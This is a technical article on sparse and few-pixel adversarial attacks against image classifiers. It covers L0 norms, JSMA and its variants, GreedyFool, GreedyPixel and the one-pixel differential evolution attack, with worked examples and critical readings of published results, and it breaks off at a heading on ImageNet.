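# Sparse and few-pixel adversarial attacks on image classifiers

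## What it means to change only a few pixels

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an image deliberately altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would still give it the original label. Most research on adversarial examples concerns dense perturbations, which shift every colour value by an amount too small to notice. A sparse attack changes only a handful of pixels, but it can change each of them by any amount.

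The experiments often use three sets of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017, *Adversarial Examples*). ImageNet is a far larger set of photographs with 1,000 classes. Researchers usually resize its images to 224 by 224 pixels and attack only a sample of them because the set is so large.

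### The classifier, the margin and the norms

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey image has one number per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels in colour, so its list has 3,072 numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the network as a function that takes this list and returns one score per class. The raw scores are called logits. A final step, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that add up to one, without changing their order. The label is the class with the highest score.

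The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. An attack succeeds exactly when it pushes the margin below zero. Suppose a picture of a cat gets 4.1 for "cat" and 3.2 for "dog", the next-highest score, so the margin is 0.9. If changing the picture brings these scores to 3.5 and 3.8, the margin falls to −0.3 and the label becomes "dog".

Write x for the original image and δ for the list of changes, so that the attacked image is x + δ. Four norms measure the size of δ:

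- L0 is the number of entries of δ that differ from zero.
- L1 is the sum of their absolute values.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, the ordinary Euclidean length.
- L-infinity is the largest absolute value among them.

Suppose a grey image of four pixels is changed by the perturbation δ = (0.6, 0, −0.3, 0.2). Three entries differ from zero, so L0 = 3. The absolute values add up to L1 = 1.1. The squares sum to 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.49, and the square root of that gives L2 = 0.7. The largest absolute change gives L-infinity = 0.6. Doubling every entry of δ would double L1, L2 and L-infinity but leave L0 at 3, which is why mathematicians do not count L0 as a true norm, though it is still commonly called one.

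The table uses a CIFAR-10 image to show more clearly how differently the norms rank the same changes. It compares turning one black pixel white with shifting every colour value by 8/255, a common budget for dense attacks.

| Change | L0 in pixels | L0 in colour values | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One black pixel turned white | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Every colour value shifted by 8/255 | 1,024 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |

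The two changes have almost the same Euclidean length. An L-infinity limit would allow the second but not the first, and an L0 limit would do the reverse.

An L0 limit caps how many entries change and is silent on how far each one moves. The only remaining restriction on size is the box constraint: every colour value of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1, since no other value is a valid colour. Attackers often go straight to the ends of that range. With three channels that are each either 0 or 1, a pixel has eight such corner values, among them black, white and pure red. (Some attacks add a separate limit on each pixel's change.)

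### What the constraint models

A sparse change can be easy to see because the altered pixels can take any colour. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, show a photograph in which their attack altered only 0.04% of the pixels, yet those pixels stand out because their colour is unrelated to their surroundings. Yuan and colleagues' description of adversarial examples as imperceptible to humans does not fit this case. The picture must still show what it showed before, which is a weaker requirement. For example, a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a few stray dots are added.

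Croce and Hein treat the L0 attack as a test of how a model copes with failed pixels or with large local changes, such as a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windshield. They consider the dense alternative, a tiny change to every pixel and colour channel, quite unrealistic in practice. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) give broken pixels in LED screens and stickers on road signs as further examples of sparse changes.

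Few-pixel attacks are only a loose match for dirt, dead sensor elements and stickers. The position and colour of a speck of dirt or a dead sensor element are accidental, while an attacker picks the worst of each, so a model that fails under attack may survive most accidental damage. Stickers differ because they cover connected areas, often with many more pixels than these attacks change. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) tested several patch sizes on ImageNet, including a square of 20 by 20 pixels. That patch contains 400 pixels, whereas the paper's budgets for scattered changes were 50 and 150. Testing with an L0 budget of 50 therefore can't show whether a model withstands a sticker of that size. For stickers of 50 pixels or fewer, the L0 test is more demanding than a patch test, because it allows every arrangement of the changed pixels, connected or not.

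### Pixels or colour values

For colour images, "L0" has two meanings. Carlini and Wagner count the pixels in which any of the three colour values differs, and do not find it meaningful to let an attacker alter one colour plane and not another. Zhong and Liu count the same way. Other authors count individual colour values. In *σ-zero*, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) let their attack change each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image independently, so a pixel whose red, green and blue all change counts as three changes.

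Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLGPA* that if an attack changes all three channels of every pixel it touches, it changes three times as many colour values as pixels, and the changed share of the image is the same in either unit. On CIFAR-10, a 1% share is about 10 pixels or 31 colour values. But an attack that changes only the red value of 30 pixels changes nearly as many colour values while touching three times as many pixels. The count of colour values alone therefore doesn't show how many pixels an attack changed.

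Any change to at most k colour values alters at most k pixels, and any change to at most k pixels alters at most 3k colour values. An attacker who may change up to 24 pixels can therefore make any change that involves 24 or fewer colour values, but none that involves more than 72.

Whether a budget counts pixels or colour values makes a large difference in practice. Croce and colleagues ran the same attack with a budget of 24 pixels and with a budget of 24 colour values. They tested it on two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design (PreAct ResNet-18), one trained to resist L2 perturbations and the other L1 perturbations. With 24 pixels, the attack raised the error rate to 85.7% on the L2 network and 81.0% on the L1 network. With 24 colour values, the rates were 63.4% and 38.3%. The L1 network's lead is therefore less than five points when the budget is counted in pixels, but 25 points when it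 is counted in colour values. Croce and colleagues call the two settings "not directly comparable", and a result for "L0 = 24" is of little use without its unit.

### Two problems

There are two questions an attacker can put to a classifier. The first asks for the fewest changes that cause an error:

minimise L0(δ), subject to: the label of x + δ is wrong, and every entry of x + δ lies in [0, 1].

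This is the minimum-change problem. Its answer is a number for each image, and papers usually report the median over a test set. If the classifier already gets x wrong, the answer is zero.

The second question fixes a pixel budget k in advance and asks for any error within it:

minimise the margin of x + δ, subject to: L0(δ) ≤ k, and every entry of x + δ lies in [0, 1].

A fixed-budget attack may change at most k pixels. It either succeeds or fails on each image, and papers report how many images it succeeds on. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) also divides gradient-based attacks into minimum-change and fixed-budget attacks, which it calls MinNorm and FixedBudget. A perfect solution to the minimum-change problem would also solve the fixed-budget problem for every k, because an attack within budget k is possible exactly when the image's minimum is k or less. Real attacks are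 imperfect, and one that also has to reduce the number of changed pixels may miss an error that a fixed-budget attack finds because it is free to change all k.

For a fixed budget, robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly and the attack fails to break. At a budget of zero, it equals ordinary accuracy. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack with k = 20 breaks 600 of those 900, robust accuracy is 30% and robust error, or the error rate under attack, is 70%. Some papers instead report the attack's success rate among the images the model originally classified correctly, which is 67% here. Readers comparing papers need to know which of the three measures each one uses.

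Robust accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy. Carlini and Wagner distinguish two ways to evaluate a network's robustness. One can construct attacks, which gives an upper bound, or prove a lower bound, which is much harder. A weak attack fails on many images that a stronger attack could change successfully, so it makes the model look more robust than it is.

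### Goals and access

Any such figure also depends on the assumed attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls for a threat model that states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It argues that without one, claims about a defence are often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The pixel budget and the box constraint set the attacker's capabilities.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model assigns a particular wrong label, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. Targeted attacks need at least as many changed pixels, because every targeted success is also an untargeted success. In principle, the minimum number of pixels for an untargeted attack is the smallest of the minimums for each possible target label. Each image has nine possible target labels on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet.

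Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the network. A white-box attacker has the whole network and can compute gradients, which measure how fast the margin would change if each colour value moved slightly. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the output. That output may include the score of every class, as Croce and colleagues assume, or only the winning label, as in the work of Zhou and colleagues. The label alone gives the attacker much less information, because it stays the same whether the margin has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1 or has not changed at all.

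### Why the search is hard

In a sparse attack, the attacker chooses a set of pixels to change, called the support, and new values for those pixels. The attacker must choose the two together because the best choice of each depends on the other.

Brute force works for a single pixel. Croce and Hein begin their attack by trying all eight corner values at every pixel, which on CIFAR-10 means 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 images. Trying every pair of pixels at corner values already requires about 33.5 million. There are some 9.3 trillion possible sets of 5 pixels and about 5.5 × 10^41 sets of 20, not counting the choice of colours. Cinà and colleagues note in *σ-zero* that finding a minimum-L0 solution is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The practical consequence, as *SparseFool* (2018) notes, is that an attack cannot in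 general guarantee finding the true minimum.

Dense attacks use gradients to handle their large search space. Projected gradient descent, the standard method, changes all colour values slightly in the direction that lowers the margin, moves the result back to the nearest point within the budget, and repeats. This suits L-infinity and L2 limits because their permitted sets are convex, so the straight line between two permitted perturbations stays inside the set. The L0 set is not convex. If two perturbations each change 20 pixels, with no pixel in common, their average changes 40 pixels by half as much and exceeds a 20-pixel budget.

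The same geometry also hinders attacks that take small steps. Once an attack has changed its k pixels by large amounts, another small step slightly changes all the other pixels too. To return to the budget, the attack keeps the k largest changes and resets the rest. This erases the new changes before they can grow, so the attack keeps the same k pixels even if they were a poor choice. Zhong and Liu report that this direct adaptation is very likely to get stuck in local optima. The attacker also cannot minimize the pixel count itself by gradient descent, because the count is flat almost everywhere and jumps when an entry reaches zero.

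Larger steps run into another difficulty. A gradient describes what happens under a slight change, and moving a pixel from black to white is not slight. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) bounds the error of the gradient's forecast for one pixel by λC/2, where C is the number of colour channels and λ measures how quickly the gradient itself can change as the pixel moves through its range. The bound does not shrink towards zero, because the step does not. The same preprint compares forecast and actual changes in the margin when one pixel joins the support. Partway through a search, the correlation between the two was 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 models, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet models, where the size of the forecast was worth next to nothing. (Gradients can also mislead for a reason of the model's own making, known as gradient masking.)

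Still, finding a support that works is easier than the vast number of supports suggests. The preprint gives a simplified example with 1,024 pixels and a budget of 20, in which 50 pixels are helpful and the attack needs any ten of them. If the attacker keeps trying new supports without knowing which pixels help, at most one try in about 70 million succeeds. If the attacker swaps one pixel at a time at random and keeps a swap only when the margin falls, about 300 steps are enough. The example assumes that the effects of separate pixels add up. This was nearly true of the swaps tested on the real networks in the study. The sum of the separate effects of inserting one pixel and removing another predicted the effect of the swap with a correlation of at least 0.95.

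## Greedy attacks that pick pixels from a saliency map

If the effects of separate pixels nearly add up, an attacker can choose pixels one at a time, recomputing after each change which one looks best to change next. Such a method is called greedy because it takes the best option at each step, even if another would lead to a better result later. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced the best-known attack of this kind, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which is white-box and targeted.

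### From derivatives to a map

JSMA begins with the Jacobian, a table of derivatives with one entry for each pair of input value and class. Each entry measures how fast the class's score changes as the input value increases. For an MNIST image, with 784 pixels and ten classes, the table has 7,840 entries.

Papernot and colleagues illustrate the idea with a tiny network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 lifts the output from 0.11 to 0.95, and the derivative has a sharp peak in that region. When either input is close to 0, the derivative is small, so an attacker has little reason to search there.

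The attack condenses the table into one number per pixel, the pixel's saliency. For a given pixel and target class, let a be the derivative of the target's score and b the sum of the derivatives of all the other classes' scores. An attacker who brightens the pixel wants a to be positive and b to be negative, so

S = a × |b| if a > 0 and b < 0, and S = 0 otherwise.

A pixel with a = 2 and b = −3 scores 6. With a = 2 and b = 3 it scores 0, because brightening it would also help the target's rivals. For an attacker who darkens pixels the signs are reversed:

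S = |a| × b if a < 0 and b > 0, and S = 0 otherwise.

The attack then runs in a loop:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Find the pixel with the highest saliency.
3. Add a fixed amount θ to its value. Papernot and colleagues settled on θ = +1, which turns any pixel fully white.
4. Drop the pixel from the search once it has reached 0 or 1, and go back to the first step.

The loop ends when the network assigns the target label, after a preset number of rounds, or when no pixels are left to change.

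### Why the pixels come in pairs

In practice very few single pixels satisfy both conditions, so the version Papernot and colleagues tested picks two pixels per round. For each pair, it adds the two a values and the two b values, then applies the same formula to the two sums.

In their example, one pixel has a target derivative of 5 and an other-class sum of 0.1. It fails the test because 0.1 is positive, although brightening it would greatly raise the target's score. A second pixel has a target derivative of −0.5 and an other-class sum of −6. It fails because brightening it would slightly lower the target's score. Together they have a = 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 and b = 0.1 − 6 = −5.9, so the pair passes, with a saliency of 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55.

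One pixel thus makes up for a small flaw in the other. But the pair search doesn't detect pixels that reinforce each other, because it only adds derivatives that the attack computes separately for each pixel.

### The MNIST experiment

Papernot and colleagues attacked LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits, using 30,000 MNIST images. They tried to make the network misclassify each image as each of the nine other digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts. The attack could change up to 14.5% of an image's pixels, which allowed 56 rounds of two pixels each.

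The attack reached the target label in 97.10% of attempts, and each attempt took less than a second. Successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the 784 pixels, or about 32 pixels. The average across all attempts was 4.44%, because the failed ones had changed as many pixels as the limit allowed.

People could still read most of the altered digits. Participants recruited on Mechanical Turk named the right digit for 90% of images with less than 14.29% of the pixels changed, compared with 95.3% of unaltered images. Above that level of change, their accuracy fell to 71%.

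The target classes 1 and 7 were hard to produce, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. This is probably because the attack only brightened pixels, so it could add strokes to a digit but not erase them. Darkening pixels instead was less effective overall, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts.

The 97% figure also depends on the network. In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) ran JSMA with the same 14.5% limit on two LeNet-5 networks. The attack succeeded in 87.34% of attempts on the network with 99.49% MNIST test accuracy, and in 96.7% on the one with 98.94%.

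### The cost of the pair search

JSMA ranks pairs of pixels again in every round, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the input size. An MNIST image has 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs. On colour images JSMA treats each colour value as a separate input, so a CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million pairs. An ImageNet image of 299 by 299 pixels has about 36 billion, some 117,000 times as many as an MNIST image, although its input is only 342 times as long.

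Papernot and colleagues saw no reason why JSMA should not work well on larger networks, but larger images turned out to be an obstacle. Carlini and Wagner could not run its search over pairs of pixels on ImageNet, and its success rate fell sharply without that search. They therefore recorded it as always failing on ImageNet.

### Logits or probabilities

The derivatives can come from the logits or from the softmax probabilities. Papernot and colleagues used the logits, because the softmax produced extreme derivative values that made the map less accurate. According to Yuan and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner switched to the softmax output. (Other papers attribute the two versions the other way round, so the name "JSMA" alone doesn't settle which one an experiment used.)

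The formula is simpler with probabilities. Because they add up to one, the other classes lose whatever the target gains, so b equals −a. The saliency of a pair is then the square of its combined target derivative, and the best pair is the two pixels with the largest target derivatives. The attacker can find these without comparing pairs, so in principle the 36 billion pairs are a problem only for the logit version.

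Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, compared the softmax and logit versions on MNIST, counting for each image only the target label that took the fewest rounds. The softmax version changed 17.9 pixels on average and the logit version 52.0. On a network trained with defensive distillation, however, the softmax version succeeded on only 0.1% of images, while the logit version succeeded on all of them. Defensive distillation drives the derivatives of the softmax output towards zero, which can leave the softmax version without usable derivatives.

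### Picks that are never revised

JSMA never undoes a change. Papernot and colleagues describe it as "a best-first heuristic search without backtracking". Setting θ = +1 turns a pixel white in one step, so the pixel leaves the search in that round and stays white even if later changes make it useless.

A small example shows how this can fail. Suppose four black pixels A, B, C and D affect the margin as follows, with x standing for each pixel's brightness:

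margin = 1 − 1.5 × max(0, x_A + x_B − 1) − 0.4 × x_C − 0.3 × x_D.

The max(0, …) term is a rectified linear unit, which is common in neural networks. It is zero unless A and B are both bright. The attacker may change two pixels.

| Pixels turned white | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | correct label |
| A only | 1.0 | correct label |
| B only | 1.0 | correct label |
| C only | 0.6 | correct label |
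| C and D | 0.3 | correct label |
| A and B | −0.5 | error |

The derivatives for A and B are zero at the start, so a greedy attack picks C, then D, and fails. A larger budget wouldn't help, because the derivatives for A and B are still zero after C and D have turned white. JSMA's pair search would miss the solution too, because it adds the derivatives of the two pixels, and the sum for A and B is zero. To find the solution, an attack would have to turn A and B white together and run the network on the result.

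Such pairs may be uncommon, since *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that the separate effects of pixels nearly added up to their combined effect. A more common problem with greedy selection is that it wastes pixels on early picks that stop being useful once the attack has made better ones.

### Freeing the target and the direction

Before JSMA starts, the attacker must choose a target label and whether to brighten or darken pixels, and either choice can be a bad one for a given image. Wiyatno and Xu removed the need for a target label by using the saliency map in reverse, so that the attack lowers the score of the correct class and stops when the classifier predicts any wrong label.

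Maximal JSMA also removes the need to choose in advance whether to brighten or darken pixels. In every round, it scores all pairs of pixels for every class, in both directions, and makes the change with the highest score. Because the direction can vary from round to round, the attack could brighten and darken the same pixel indefinitely. To prevent this, it records the last direction in which each pixel changed and removes a pixel from the search when its direction reverses.

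On the MNIST network used to compare logits and probabilities, the softmax version of Maximal JSMA changed 14.1 pixels on average, compared with 17.9 for the original JSMA. On CIFAR-10, it changed more values than the original, 19.1 compared with 15.5. The comparison favors the original because its figures use the best target label for each image, which an attacker can identify only by trying all nine, whereas Maximal JSMA finds an error in a single run.

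Combey and colleagues tested both of Wiyatno and Xu's variants on 1,000 images from GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. Maximal JSMA succeeded on 98.44% of the images and the simpler untargeted variant on 91.35%, but Maximal JSMA's wider search took about twice as long.

### Weighting the map

Combey and colleagues identified a different flaw. The sum b gives every other class the same weight, including classes whose probability is already close to zero. Suppose the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.5, the target class 0.49, a third class 0.01 and seven more classes zero. The target only has to overtake class 1. Suppose also that two pixels raise the target's logit equally. The first lowers the logit of class 1 at a rate of 1, so b = −1. The second lowers the logits of the seven zero-probability classes at the same rate and doesn't affect class 1, so b = −7. JSMA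 scores the second pixel seven times as high, although lowering those seven logits doesn't help the target.

Weighted JSMA multiplies each class's derivative by that class's current probability, then adds the products. The first pixel then has b = −0.5 and the second has b = 0. This weighting follows from calculus, because the same weighted sum appears in the derivative of the log of the target's probability.

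Taylor JSMA corrects for the box constraint. A pixel at 0.95 can rise by only 0.05, however large its derivative. The attack therefore multiplies each derivative by the amount the pixel can still rise, which is 1 minus its current value.

The table gives results for targeted attacks on correctly classified test images. The attacks could change up to 14.5% of the pixels on MNIST and 3.7% of the colour values on CIFAR-10. Mean changes are averaged over successful attempts only, in pixels for MNIST and in colour values for CIFAR-10.

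| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST mean changes | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 mean changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.34% | 44.63 | 84.91% | 46.13 |
| Weighted JSMA | 96.98% | 38.10 | 94.99% | 38.82 |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.68% | 35.50 | 96.96% | 37.45 |

The means probably understate the improvement, because the better attacks also succeed on harder images, which tend to need more changes. The new versions are also faster, because they need fewer rounds and each round takes almost the same time as before. But they still rank pairs and never undo a pick.

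### Adding pixels, then removing them

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool*, dealt with both the cost of pairs and the waste. Their white-box attack has two stages.

In its first stage, GreedyFool computes the gradient of the margin at the current image and adds the pixel with the largest gradient to the support. When each pixel may change only a little, it adds several at a time. It then moves all the pixels in the support along the latest gradient, and repeats these steps until the network misclassifies the image. It does not rank pairs of pixels, and it can keep changing the colour of pixels it picked earlier.

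The second stage removes unnecessary pixels from the attack. It restores the original colour of the pixel with the smallest change, then tries the remaining changes at a range of strengths. If the network still misclassifies the image at any of them, the attack drops the pixel permanently. Otherwise, it marks the pixel as necessary and moves on to the next.

Dong and colleagues measured the effect of the second stage on ImageNet with an Inception-v3 network, allowing each colour value to change by at most 10/255. The first stage alone changed 537.10 pixels on average. The second stage reduced this to 426.77 by removing unnecessary pixels, about a fifth of the greedy picks. Using only the signs of the gradient entries in the first stage, as many dense attacks do with little loss, had a larger effect, raising the average to 1,149.39 pixels.

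In an untargeted test on CIFAR-10, with no limit on each pixel's change beyond the box constraint, GreedyFool needed 5.98 pixels on average and JSMA 18.51. Dong and colleagues left JSMA out of their ImageNet tests because it was too slow. Their full attack also uses a map produced by a separate network to avoid places where a change would be conspicuous. This raised the average number of pixels from 426.77 to 552.11 in the ImageNet test with the 10/255 limit.

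GreedyFool's second stage can only remove pixels from the perturbed set. It never swaps a pixel for a better one outside the set, so it can't correct a first stage that selected pixels in the wrong part of the image. In the four-pixel example, GreedyFool would never add A or B, because their gradients are zero.

### Testing each change on the model

The attacks described so far use derivatives to predict the effect of a large change. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses them only to decide the order in which to try pixels. The attack is mainly black-box, so the gradients come from a surrogate, a different network that the attacker has access to. GreedyPixel starts with the pixels where the surrogate's gradient is largest and works down.

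At each pixel, GreedyPixel shifts the three colour channels up or down by a fixed amount, in all eight combinations, and submits each version to the target model. It keeps the best version if that lowers the margin; otherwise it leaves the pixel unchanged. A misleading surrogate can therefore waste queries, but it can't make the attack accept a change that doesn't lower the margin. After the last pixel on the list, GreedyPixel starts again from the top and can change the colours it chose earlier.

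A full pass of GreedyPixel takes 8,192 queries on a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 on a 224 by 224 ImageNet image. Wang and colleagues allowed 20,000 queries, enough to try 2,500 of the ImageNet image's 50,176 pixels. GreedyPixel isn't a pure L0 attack. Two of its three settings limit how much each colour value can change, and none sets a pixel budget in advance.

A full pass guarantees that no change to a single pixel can lower the margin further only if the attack accepts no change during that pass. Wang and colleagues state that one full pass is enough, but the attack tests the first pixels before it changes the later ones. The eight options don't include undoing a change, so a pixel that has entered the support normally stays there, even if it is no longer useful.

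Repeated passes don't solve the problem of A and B either. On every pass, GreedyPixel would turn A white, reject the change because the margin stays at 1.0, and then do the same with B. An attack can find that pair only if it changes both pixels before evaluating the result, or if it sometimes keeps a change that has not yet helped.

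## The one-pixel attack and how it was received

Greedy attacks choose pixels one at a time, whereas a one-pixel attack only has to find one position and one colour. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) measured how often a search can find a pixel that fools the classifier. They credit Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan with the only earlier mention of single-pixel failures, which served as the starting point for a local search that changed about 30 pixels.

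Su and colleagues had two main reasons for studying one-pixel attacks. They thought limiting the number of changed pixels was a direct way to keep an attack inconspicuous, and one-pixel attacks search the space around an image differently from dense attacks. For example, a greyscale image of three pixels is a point in three-dimensional space. A dense attack searches a small region around that point. A one-pixel attack searches the three lines through the point parallel to the axes, as far as the valid range allows, and a two-pixel attack searches the three planes that each contain two of those lines.

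A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and each can take about 16.8 million colours, so there are about 17 billion possible one-pixel changes. Croce and Hein's corner search tests 8,192 of them. Su and colleagues let the colour vary freely and searched with differential evolution, an optimisation method that Storn and Price published in 1997.

### A population of candidate pixels

Each candidate is a list of five numbers: the pixel's column x, its row y, and its red, green and blue values on a scale from 0 to 255. A targeted attack on CIFAR-10 runs as follows:

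1. Draw 400 candidates at random. Every position is equally likely. The colour values follow a bell curve with mean 128 and standard deviation 127, so nearly a third of them land outside the valid range.
2. For each candidate, the parent, make one child by combining three randomly chosen candidates.
3. Put the child's pixel into the image, submit the image to the network and read the probability of the target label.
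4. Keep the child if it gives the target a higher probability than the parent does. Otherwise keep the parent.
5. Return to step 2, for at most 100 generations.

The search stops early once the target class's probability passes 50%, or 90% in a later version of the paper by Su and colleagues. Because the attack is black-box, it also works on networks whose gradients are hard to compute or don't exist.

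The child in step 2 comes from the formula

child = r1 + F × (r2 − r3), with F = 0.5,

where r1, r2 and r3 are the three chosen candidates. The difference between two candidates thus sets the length and direction of the step. Steps are long while the candidates are scattered over the image, and they shrink as the candidates gather in one place. Many versions of differential evolution then mix the child with its parent, which is called crossover. Su and colleagues left crossover out, so a child need not resemble the parent it competes with.

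### One generation by hand

Suppose the population has four candidates instead of 400, the image shows a cat, and the target label is "dog". Each child then comes from the three candidates other than its parent. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| | Parent (x, y, R, G, B) | "Dog" | Child | "Dog" | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 10, 40, 200, 80) | 0.10 | B + 0.5 × (C − D) = (14, 23, 230, 60, 50) | 0.41 | child |
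| B | (12, 20, 240, 40, 20) | 0.30 | C + 0.5 × (D − A) = (22, 25, 290, −30, 80) | 0.27 | parent |
| C | (18, 22, 200, 60, 100) | 0.22 | D + 0.5 × (A − B) = (11, 11, 120, 100, 70) | 0.15 | parent |
| D | (14, 16, 220, 20, 40) | 0.18 | A + 0.5 × (B − C) = (3, 9, 60, 190, 40) | 0.20 | child |

For A's child, C minus D is (4, 6, −20, 40, 60). Half of that is (2, 3, −10, 20, 30), and adding it to B gives (14, 23, 230, 60, 50), a reddish pixel two columns and three rows away from B's. B's child has a red value of 290 and a green value of −30, which the attack must clip to 255 and 0 before submitting the image.

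The best probability rises from 0.30 to 0.41 in this generation. B's child would have improved on C or D, but it competes only with B and loses. A greenish pixel near the left edge replaces D, although it scores just 0.20. These one-to-one contests stop the best candidates from quickly taking over the population, so the search continues in several parts of the image.

One version of the paper prints the formula with a plus sign, r1 + F × (r2 + r3), which is almost certainly a misprint. With the plus sign, A's child would be (28, 39, 450, 80, 90), which lies outside a 32 by 32 image and has an impossible red value. Other children would also tend to fall outside the image, because the average starting coordinate is 16.5 and the formula would double it to 33. The later version prints the minus sign, as standard differential evolution requires.

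### Results on the Kaggle images

Su and colleagues attacked three networks trained on CIFAR-10: the All Convolutional Network (AllConv), Network in Network (NiN) and VGG16. For their main experiment they drew 500 images per network from the test set of a Kaggle competition on CIFAR-10. That set holds 300,000 images, many more than the original CIFAR-10, and includes images that were duplicated, rotated, clipped, blurred or given a few random bad pixels. Nobody has released the procedure that produced these alterations.

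For each image, the attack targeted each of the nine other classes separately. An untargeted attack counted as successful if at least one of the nine attempts worked. Each attempt could use about 40,000 queries, so a single image could take about 360,000.

The table also includes a random search on the Kaggle images and a second experiment on the original CIFAR-10 test set.

| | AllConv | NiN | VGG16 |
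|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 86.94% | 87.70% | 85.45% |
| Kaggle images, one given target | 19.82% | 23.15% | 17.09% |
| Kaggle images, any other label | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Kaggle images, random search, any other label | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |
| Original test set, one given target | 3.56% | 4.93% | 6.00% |
| Original test set, any other label | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |

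The later text gives 71.66% for NiN instead of 72.85%, which lowers the average over the three networks from 68.36% to 67.97%. (Neither text explains how 500 images could produce a rate such as 68.71%, since every rate on 500 images is a multiple of 0.2%.)

The Kaggle rates differ from the usual attack success rates because Su and colleagues kept images that the network had already misclassified. They treated the network's original prediction as the true label, so the attack succeeded whenever it changed that prediction. If the network classified a cat as a dog and changing one pixel corrected the prediction to "cat", that would also count as a success.

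Successful attacks took an average of 16,000 queries on AllConv, 12,400 on NiN and 20,000 on VGG16. The corner search would have taken 8,192 and found any corner value that worked. Differential evolution can also find intermediate colours, but on these small images it doesn't save queries over brute force. The attacks changed each colour channel of the chosen pixel by an average of 123 to 145 out of 255, about half the full range.

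Some pairs of classes were much easier to confuse than others. Changing one pixel often led a network to classify a cat as a dog, but hardly ever as an automobile. The pattern was nearly symmetrical, with exceptions such as ships on NiN, which were easy to turn into other classes even though other classes were hard to turn into ships. Su and colleagues also found a rare dog image that a single pixel could turn into any of the nine other classes, each with about 100% confidence.

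The attack succeeded much more often when it could change more pixels. On AllConv, the untargeted success rate rose from 68.71% with one pixel to 86.53% with three, and the targeted rate rose from 19.82% to 40.57%. With five pixels, the rates were 86.34% and 44.00%. An attacker allowed five pixels can still change only three, so the best achievable untargeted rate on the same network and images can't be lower with five. Su and colleagues say they used AllConv throughout the experiment but label the five-pixel results as NiN's, so the small drop could reflect either a different network or an incomplete search.

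### How much the search contributes

The random search shows how many of these failures can be found without a guided search. Su and colleagues made 100 attempts on each image, each changing one random pixel to a random colour. This changed the label of 49.70% of the images on AllConv and 41.72% on NiN, but only 15.57% on VGG16. They conclude that pixels that can change the label are quite common on AllConv and NiN.

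The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of differential evolution. Su and colleagues state that both methods used 80,000 evaluations, which matches neither 100 random tries per image nor the limit of about 40,000 queries per attempt. If the random search had 100 tries, differential evolution had hundreds of times as many. If 0.7% of all one-pixel changes would alter an image's label, 100 random tries would find one about half the time, while 16,000 would almost always succeed. A random search with the same number of queries would therefore have been a better baseline, especially for VGG16, where effective pixels seem to be rarer.

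### The original CIFAR-10 test set

On the original test set, Su and colleagues attacked 500 images per network, all of which the network had classified correctly. Altering one pixel changed the label of 22.60% of the images on AllConv, 35.20% on NiN and 31.40% on VGG16.

Leaving out the misclassified images can explain only a small part of the drop. AllConv misclassified about 13% of images in the first experiment. Even if the attack had succeeded on all of those, removing them would have lowered the success rate from 68.71% to about 64%, far above the observed 22.60%. Su and colleagues also slightly altered the structure of AllConv and NiN, but they mention no such change to VGG16, whose rate still fell by half. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the images. Su and colleagues likewise suggest that the original images contain less noise, so the networks classify them more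 accurately and confidently.

The networks' robustness ranking also changed. AllConv was the hardest to attack on the original images, but VGG16 was the hardest on the Kaggle images. One-pixel robustness rankings on one test set are therefore a poor guide to rankings on another.

For a given target label, the success rate fell to between 3.56% and 6.00%. Su and colleagues used a shorter search for these attacks, with 300 candidates and 50 generations, because attacks on the Kaggle images had succeeded early. The shorter search may have missed some successful attacks. But the untargeted rate calculated from the same runs was 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33%, close to the rates from the direct untargeted attack. The two methods used different searches and different numbers of images, so their agreement suggests that neither missed a large share of the vulnerable images.

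### One pixel on ImageNet

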